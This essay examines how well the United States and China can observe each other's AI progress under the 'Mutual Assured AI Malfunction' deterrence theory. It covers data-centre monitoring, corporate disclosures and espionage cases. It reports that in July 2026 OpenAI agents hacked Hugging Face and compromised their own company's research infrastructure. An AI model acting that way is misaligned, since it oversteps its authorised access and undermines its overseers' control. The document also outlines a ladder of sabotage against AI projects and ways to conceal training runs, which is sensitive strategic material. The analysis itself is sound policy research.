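# How well the United States and China can see each other's AI progress, and what the difference means for deterrence

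## What is there to observe, and why does deterrence depend on it?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and companies do most of the work in both countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known in the United States, as are DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds AI at or near the best level of the day. It produces models, which are software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. Computers adjust the weights step by step during training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training requires compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models, and the most ambitious training runs need enormous amounts of it.

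The United States and China each want to know how far the other has got with AI, and observability is how reliably and how soon they can find out. States have always spied on each other's technology, but a theory of deterrence proposed in March 2025 made observability more important. Under that theory, peace between the two countries depends on their seeing each other's AI projects fairly well.

### Deterrence by sabotage

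The theory comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state considering a bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, and that should deter it from trying. The paper describes the great powers as already in this situation and recommends ways to keep it stable.

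The argument starts from the fear that a state will build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That state might then develop weapons that could subdue its rivals while their nuclear forces stayed intact, such as a cyberweapon that could knock out a whole country's infrastructure at once. Worse, it might neutralize those nuclear forces, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence, and then dictate terms to everyone. Other governments would have cause for alarm even if the state meant no harm, because its engineers might lose control of the AI, and the damage would then spread beyond its borders.

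Some researchers dispute the premise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the gap between the leading countries may stay small, that the laggard could steal the leader's model, and that nuclear forces may hold out against AI-devised threats. But deterrence depends on what governments believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments could be extremely concerned about one state alone having such AI, even while it remains deeply uncertain whether lasting dominance is technically possible. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

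On the MAIM account, the quickest route to superintelligence is intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. Because of this speed, a lead of a few months might matter a great deal, and they propose recursion as the red line, the development that a state signals, openly or implicitly, would provoke a strike, meaning any act intended to disable a rival's AI project.

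*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the moves a state could make against a rival's AI projects as an escalation ladder, starting with espionage. Intelligence services read a lab's internal messages and get into its employees' phones to learn what they could attack. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the training data or the weights, or hackers make the chips fail more often than usual. The victim may never be sure that anyone interfered, because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally a wider conflict that threatens things unrelated to AI. The ladder places theft of model weights at the level of covert sabotage, one step above ordinary spying. In practice that step may be small, since a spy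 with enough access to copy the weights may well have enough to damage them.

In this scheme, espionage is the mildest action a state can take against a rival's project, and it also provides the evidence the state uses to decide whether to take harsher action.

### Why someone has to see the line being crossed

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, and a missile attack is obvious. MAIM relies on pre-emption, so the threatened state has to act before the superintelligence exists, based on activity inside a foreign company's computers. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, beginning with a clear red line and clear visibility, and find both missing in AI. Progress is gradual, so there is no single moment to react to. A state might hide its data centres or spread the work across many of them. A rival that sees the whole project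 may still misjudge how dangerous the resulting AI is.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: the rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and to communicate where it is.

Deterrence depends on monitoring because a threat changes behaviour only when the side making it can tell whether the other side has crossed the line, and the other side believes this. If a state can cross unseen, it has little reason to heed the threat. It also has little reason to do so if it expects to be struck even when it stays on the permitted side, because restraint would not protect it.

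The rival must also be able to notice a recursion, decide on a response and carry it out before the recursion finishes. A rival that takes three months to notice would have nine months left to respond to a year-long recursion, but would notice a three-week one only after it had ended. MIRI considers it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. Neither side can appeal to experience, because no such recursion has yet run its course.

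Hendrycks and Khoja also respond that red lines need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. This is a fair point about where a line lies, but it does less to answer the worry about detecting when a rival has crossed it. When a cyberattack takes down a power grid, the victim knows within minutes. An American intelligence officer trying to establish whether a Chinese lab's AI agents are designing their own successors, or merely writing software under supervision, has no such visible event to rely on, and the lab itself may have moved from one to the other without a clear break.

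### Inputs, lab activity and outputs

A foreign government might look at three kinds of evidence: inputs, the activity inside a lab, and outputs. These differ in what they reveal and how late they reveal it.

The inputs to AI development are chips, electricity, data centres and people. They can be seen early, since satellites can photograph a data centre under construction long before anything is trained there. They are also large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, at about 130 megawatts. On a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks argued that a crash programme could not be kept secret, because satellites would pick up a giant data centre in the desert and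 people would notice if several hundred top researchers suddenly went missing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions cooling technicians and hardware vendors, as well as researchers, as people whose accounts could expose an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared images and the records of companies that supply data centre components as other possible sources of evidence.

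Inputs are easier to hide than Hendrycks's desert example suggests. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could, under demanding conditions, conceal a training run on the scale of 100,000 H100s beneath the sea, with hands-on maintenance as the main obstacle. Satellites would probably observe the construction well and the finished site much less well. The paper also finds that the easiest way to hide a data centre is to disguise it as an ordinary industrial building on land, with equipment arriving in ordinary shipments and staff who come and go unnoticed.

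Electricity use is a weaker clue than the 130-megawatt figure suggests. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw heavy power around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that monitoring power use requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival's utility is unlikely to give. It also cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount because it omits some facilities, including Chinese ones. With a fourfold range as the baseline, an extra data centre would be hard to spot. The computing that chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues, work that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 50 in two years. Developers can also split a training run across many small, inconspicuous sites.

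Even with an accurate count, a government can learn how much AI work a rival could do but very little about which work it is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests, so compute is a good rough guide to capability. But better algorithms can raise capability without more compute. And a satellite image of a data centre looks much the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running an intelligence recursion.

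The MAIM red line concerns what happens inside the lab, including which models are in training, how well they perform, and how much of the research AI systems carry out by themselves. Little of this is visible from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions that large training runs may leave a characteristic pattern in network traffic, but such a pattern shows only that a run is under way, not what it will produce. To learn more, a government needs a spy, a hacked account, a leak, or an inspector whom the rival has agreed to let in. A good source can provide almost current information, but a government without one may have to wait until the company releases something.

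Even a good source has limits, because developers are often guessing about what their models will be able to do. MIRI stresses that companies have not been able to predict how well their next model will do a given task, such as finding weaknesses in software, and that refinements can improve a model considerably after its main training. A spy who read every internal message would be relying on the staff's opinions, some of them mistaken, and would have to interpret them from abroad.

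Outputs are the released models and their test scores. They give the best evidence of what a rival's AI can do, because anyone with access can try the model directly. Foreign experts can also study the inner workings of an open-weight model, since the developer lets anyone download its weights. Test scores are reported more precisely than the tests justify, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently off target. Delay is a larger drawback, because a release shows what a company had achieved when it finished that model, and the company picks the release date. A state in the middle of a recursion would have strong reason to release nothing, so outputs are least informative in the case MAIM is meant to address.

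### Two ways of being wrong

The early evidence is ambiguous and the clear evidence comes late, so two opposite errors are possible. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has written books on government secrecy and leaks, centres his criticism of MAIM on these errors. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) illustrates each with an imaginary Chinese case.

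In a false positive, a state wrongly believes that its rival is close to a breakthrough. For example, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington would then activate its sabotage plans, and Beijing, which had crossed no line, might retaliate. In a false negative, a state misses a breakthrough that is under way. American spy agencies might miss a powerful new architecture (a model's basic design), and China would reach superintelligence without anyone trying to stop it.

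In the chip stockpile case, a government reads too much into an input, and in the architecture case it never sees the lab's activity. With the same evidence, it can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. If it acts on weaker signs, it will miss fewer breakthroughs but mistakenly sabotage more cloud services. Only better observation reduces both errors. Arnold goes on to describe how the uncertainty might push each side to strike first.

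Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this, but reply that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes steps to improve visibility, such as verification. This gives some reason to prefer MAIM to an unregulated race, but it does not refute Arnold's description of the problem.

### Does China have the easier task?

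*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly treats observation as a problem the great powers share and can manage. It cites the "relative ease" of espionage and sabotage against a rival's project, and says a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service many offices use, would be enough to spy on most companies. It does not address whether this method would work equally well in San Francisco and Hangzhou.

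Arnold thinks it would not. He writes that China "might have the easier task". At least a dozen American labs work on frontier models, and he finds security shockingly lax even in the largest of them. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that can demand their help at any time and faces far fewer restrictions on watching its own citizens for signs of spying. He concludes that American intelligence is at a serious disadvantage, though he grants that it benefits from Chinese firms increasingly publishing their models openly, which lets foreigners examine them.

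Hendrycks has conceded much of this. In the Lawfare interview with Frazier and colleagues, he said that China hardly needed to expand its espionage because the United States was "basically an open book" on AI, whereas the United States would benefit from better spying on programmes abroad. The two men therefore disagree more about whether deterrence can work despite this asymmetry than about the asymmetry itself.

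Arnold's claim conflates how much a country discloses with how well it keeps its secrets. Disclosure covers the papers, models, test results and plans that its companies voluntarily release. A lab can publish a great deal and still guard its next training run closely, or publish nothing and still be hacked. Most of Arnold's evidence for an exposed America is about weak security, and his evidence for a closed China is about strong counterintelligence. His one remark about voluntary disclosure, on open Chinese models, is evidence against his claim.

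The difference between published and stolen information matters for deterrence. When an American company publishes a result, Washington knows that Beijing has it. When Chinese hackers read the company's messages, Washington may not know what Beijing has learned, and Beijing cannot reveal it without giving away its source. A state can therefore be highly visible to its rival and get none of the reassurance that visibility should bring. Whether China has the easier task of observing its rival must be judged separately for what each country's companies publish and for what the other side's spies can take.

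## What do American AI companies make public?

An analyst in Beijing can legally follow American AI through what the companies publish. The usual place to start is the system card, a document that a lab releases with a new model to report its test results and the dangers its testers noticed. Labs also publish risk reports and accounts of accidents, and Anthropic has now disclosed its finances because it wants to sell shares to the public.

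### From system cards to resignation letters

Some system cards now include an estimate of the company's own rate of progress. Anthropic's card for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's rate of improvement at 1.7 times its earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Outsiders check some of these claims. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, partly because the company relied on a staff survey too flawed to show much about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case depended substantially on evidence outsiders could not see. Such reviews help foreign readers decide which of a company's claims deserve weight.

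After accidents, companies publish details they would otherwise keep private. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later published an account, with dates, of which training it had stopped in response and for how long.

Financial disclosure is newer. Anthropic filed its 400-page *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. American law requires this prospectus before a public sale of shares, and anyone can read it. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

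Journalists also publish information that companies have not chosen to release. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning method code-named Strawberry, which led to the o1 model the company released two months later. Such leaks come out before the official release, but they usually rely on unnamed sources, and readers abroad can do little to check them.

Other insiders speak under their own names. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in September 2026 on the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the same month and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A foreign government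 learns little about any particular model from such statements, but it learns that people with inside knowledge are worried, which it could not learn from test scores.

### Published, or filed with a regulator

Most of this disclosure is voluntary. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), public information on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The first binding US rules have come from individual states.

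California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and material related to cybersecurity or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

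Developers give other information only to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, normally every three months. California exempts both kinds of filing from its public records law. An intelligence recursion would take place during internal use, so neither the American public nor a law-abiding foreign analyst can read the filings most relevant to MAIM's red line.

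New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but allows 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. The European Union's rules also apply to American companies that offer their models there. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including how they trained the model and how much computation that took, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission about them and report serious incidents. EU officials must keep the technical documentation confidential, so the AI Office may know the size of an American training run when the public can only guess. This also makes the office's files another potential target for spies.

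### American AI in autumn 2026, from public pages

Suppose that the analyst in Beijing sits down in mid-November 2026 to write a report on American progress, using public pages alone.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a free dataset of large data centres. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts, roughly eight times the draw of 100,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. The ranking also projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. In a separate series, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre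 has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much of this an outsider can work out. The researchers buy satellite pictures, look for rows of backup generators, and count the fans on the cooling equipment, which indicate power use because nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. They then search for the air-quality permits that American local authorities require for diesel generators. Many authorities put the applications online, often with blueprints and the number of planned buildings. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

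Epoch's estimates are uncertain and incomplete. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, its researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They think about four in five of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Their dataset covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 per cent), and they often cannot tell which company is using a site.

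Anthropic's prospectus fills some of that gap. The company has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, over terms running into 2029. The payments would come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes these terms, along with a commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. From Anthropic's own disclosure, our analyst can therefore expect the company's compute to grow substantially around the end of 2026.

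A Chinese analyst would have the most trouble observing activity inside American AI labs, which satellites cannot show, but the companies disclose some of it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automated research, which *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes as a red line.

On 17 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale behind this figure. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal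 platform at any one time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared eleven days earlier, uses different measures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and people still chose what to work on.

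OpenAI also described how its safety measures had affected training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and computing for this kind of training fell sharply. On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that its flagship model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. An analyst who saw only a headline about the August restrictions would have overestimated how much OpenAI had slowed down.

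She could turn to METR again for the overall pace. Its researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

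She could reasonably conclude that at least one leading American lab had roughly doubled its pace, that AI now did a large part of the research under supervision, and that full recursive self-improvement had not begun. Few states have ever been able to learn this much about a rival's most important technology from public sources.

The main difficulty with this evidence is that the companies produced most of it themselves. To build its index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and other instances of Claude assigned the ratings. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Neither company's figures translate directly into the speed of progress. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures, because the work agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck. In informal polls, Anthropic's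 staff put the productivity gain from their best internal model at about 12 times, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

The companies also have conflicting reasons to slant the numbers they publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes recursive self-improvement to be the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it "closing the loop"). A company that sells shares on such a plan gains from looking well advanced, but it also gains from looking cautious to regulators and a nervous public. METR compared a public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). A foreign reader who trusted the public report would have worried too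 little.

### Readers in China

Chinese readers had Anthropic's September figures within hours. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, went online at 7.19 a.m. China time on 18 September, which was still the afternoon of the 17th in San Francisco. It reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, defined the levels and explained how Anthropic built the index.

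China also has an official system for collecting open material on foreign science and technology. William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and Huey-Meei Chang, both of CSET, described it in *China's STI Operations* (2021; STI stands for science and technology intelligence). The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, reports to the science ministry and belongs to a nationwide network of organisations that gather foreign papers, patents and other open material. Their staff sort it and pass it on to officials and to scientists who can use it. Hannas and Chang found that China turns to open sources first for intelligence, and that its top leaders take a personal interest in the results.

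Hannas and Chang saw no American equivalent. The CIA has an office for open sources, the Open Source Enterprise, and military centres study foreign weapons. But American agencies mostly use public material to support secret reporting, and they give science low priority. Hannas and Chang proposed a national centre for analysing foreign science and technology. CSET translates Chinese documents for anyone to read, but it is a university research centre with a small staff.

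Public information about American AI helps a rival only if someone notices it, understands it and passes it to people who can use it. China has employed people to do this since the 1950s. They aren't responsible for every Chinese advance, since an engineer at DeepSeek can read a system card without government help. They are probably most useful for finding information that busy engineers wouldn't look for, in permits, supplier contracts and obscure conference papers.

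### What stays inside the labs

The analyst's November report would contain little about the newest models. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR's findings came out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR's readers learned that these models existed between a few weeks and four months after training ended. They also learned roughly when it had ended, but they could not try the models.

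When METR included non-public models, the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from the 1.7 times in the Haiku card to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Companies' internal use of AI is even harder to track. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. The companies choose what to release, and they sometimes tell a cautious official more than they tell the public. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public August report said the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two, while the private version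 said it might plausibly have passed that level.

Of these secrets, companies guard research methods most closely. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

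For deterrence, it makes some sense to publish conclusions about a lab's progress and withhold the details. A rival government needs to know how far the lab has got, and it can know that without knowing the lab's methods. But without the evidence, it has to take the conclusions on trust. American readers may be willing to trust METR, which takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models. Officials in Beijing have less reason to rely on an American nonprofit when the company hosting it decided what it could publish.

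### More open or less since 2025?

American companies had been disclosing less about their research methods and training for years. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop is only a rough guide to American disclosure, because Stanford's researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, which included some Chinese ones. They found developers especially secretive about training data and compute.

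By contrast, companies now disclose more about the pace of their research. Anthropic and OpenAI first published their automation figures in 2026, and METR's long stay inside a lab was also new that year. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to bring in permanent outside evaluators. OpenAI goes further and argues that the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. Until such a law exists, either company can stop publishing whenever it likes, and would be most tempted to do so if its figures began to frighten people.

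More disclosure may not be enough to keep foreign analysts up to date. If a lab starts improving its models twice as fast, keeping a model private for three months hides as much progress as keeping one private for six months used to. American companies could therefore become harder to follow even if they kept publishing as much as they do today, with the same delay.

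## What does China obtain by espionage and distillation?

A foreign government can get American labs' private research methods and unreleased models only by stealing them. Its spies can hack a lab or recruit someone who works there. Chinese companies can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This requires access only to a model the lab has already released.

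China can gain technology through espionage and distillation without learning how far a lab has progressed. A stolen chip design could help China make a better chip, but it wouldn't show whether the lab's next model can do research by itself. A spy who read the lab's internal messages for a week might find that out, even without getting any technology China could use. MAIM depends on knowing a lab's progress, but most of the public evidence concerns stolen technology.

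### How easily could spies get in?

The boldest public claim is that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. It comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written by the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year studying how the United States might build and protect a national superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. They also inspected data centres with former special forces soldiers.

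Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that the brothers learned of from officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, they targeted a component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two weaknesses that would let a state steal model weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's Slack channels, but it stayed unfixed for months. In an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, lab insiders told the brothers that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and staff at one lab joked that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab".

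The brothers also write that, at any given time, Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies and Chinese agencies are free to. One former researcher told them that labs were cracking down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the brothers blacked out parts of the text and randomized the length of the gaps so that readers can't tell how much is missing. They told TIME that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House, which did not comment. They heard about the data centre theft second-hand, and the public account doesn't identify the company, date or culprit. OpenAI told TIME that the claims about its own security "appear outdated", and the brothers accept that the labs' security has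 improved somewhat. Many of the insiders in the earlier investigation were unhappy with their employers' security. They were well placed to notice failures, but they may also have assumed the worst.

One of the public cases they cite is weaker evidence than they suggest. They include a Chinese hacking group's fraudulent emails to OpenAI staff in a list of efforts, "some" of which they say succeeded. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that its filters stopped those emails before they reached anyone's work inbox.

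The words "almost certainly" therefore rest largely on a reasonable inference from weak defences and a capable attacker. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made much the same argument to TIME, saying that criminal gangs have stolen intellectual property from the chip designer Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far better than any gang. The study gives outsiders good reason to think that Chinese spies could get into the labs, but very little evidence of whether they have or what they may have taken.

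### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security for labs. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
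| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking service on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the world's best services on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

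If Beijing believed an American lab was close to superintelligence, it would presumably mount an operation like those in the last row. RAND thought no lab could yet withstand one, and that reaching level 5 would probably require help from the national security agencies.

Labs rarely rate themselves on this scale, but their policies contain some clues. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its most capable models. The standard covers criminal groups and ordinary insiders but not state hackers who specifically target the company, which puts it nearer to level 3 than to level 4. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's judgement that level 5 was not yet possible. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. That is a goal for future models, so it doesn't show how well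 Google protects its current ones.

Events in 2026 don't suggest that the labs are better protected than these policies imply. In July, OpenAI agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. They were already running on its systems, which gave them an advantage over any foreign hacker, but a company that failed to contain its own software would probably struggle against a determined state.

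RAND's scale also measures only how well a lab protects its weights, which are stored in very large files on a limited number of machines. But knowledge of a lab's progress is spread across the messages, laptops and conversations of thousands of employees. A lab could reach level 4 and still be unable to stop a foreign government from learning how its latest training run went.

### Thefts and break-ins on the record

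The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account, including descriptions of the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. While still employed there, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the government in Shanghai, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

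Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Under American law, stealing trade secrets is economic espionage if the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, even if no government asked for it. Ding appears to have acted for private gain, hoping that the Chinese state would reward him. A rival could use the files he stole to build better data centres, but would learn little from them about how good Google's next model was.

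In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024. The public evidence shows neither state direction nor an obvious gain for anyone, though the executives' view of the culprit is hard to assess because they never asked the FBI to investigate. Anyone reading the forum could have learned a good deal about OpenAI's progress, so of all the cases this one comes closest to the espionage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where a flaw in an office messaging service is enough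 to follow a company's work.

Harris and Harris also cite a 2023 theft from Microsoft in which Chinese state direction is much clearer. Hackers whom American officials linked to the Chinese government obtained a cryptographic key and used it to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They were after government secrets and are not publicly known to have taken AI models. But OpenAI was training its models in Microsoft's cloud at the time, so the theft shows what kind of attacker the labs' suppliers face.

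An extortion gang called Lapsus$ carried out the Nvidia theft that Allen mentioned, breaking in during February 2022. A London jury later found that two teenagers had taken part in the gang's hacking. They wanted money and notoriety, and no government seems to have been involved.

Some losses involve no spying. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, cites two incidents from early 2026. Unauthorized people reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the full source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, leaked by accident. Graylin does not attribute either incident to Beijing. He uses them to argue that software and know-how are almost impossible to secure.

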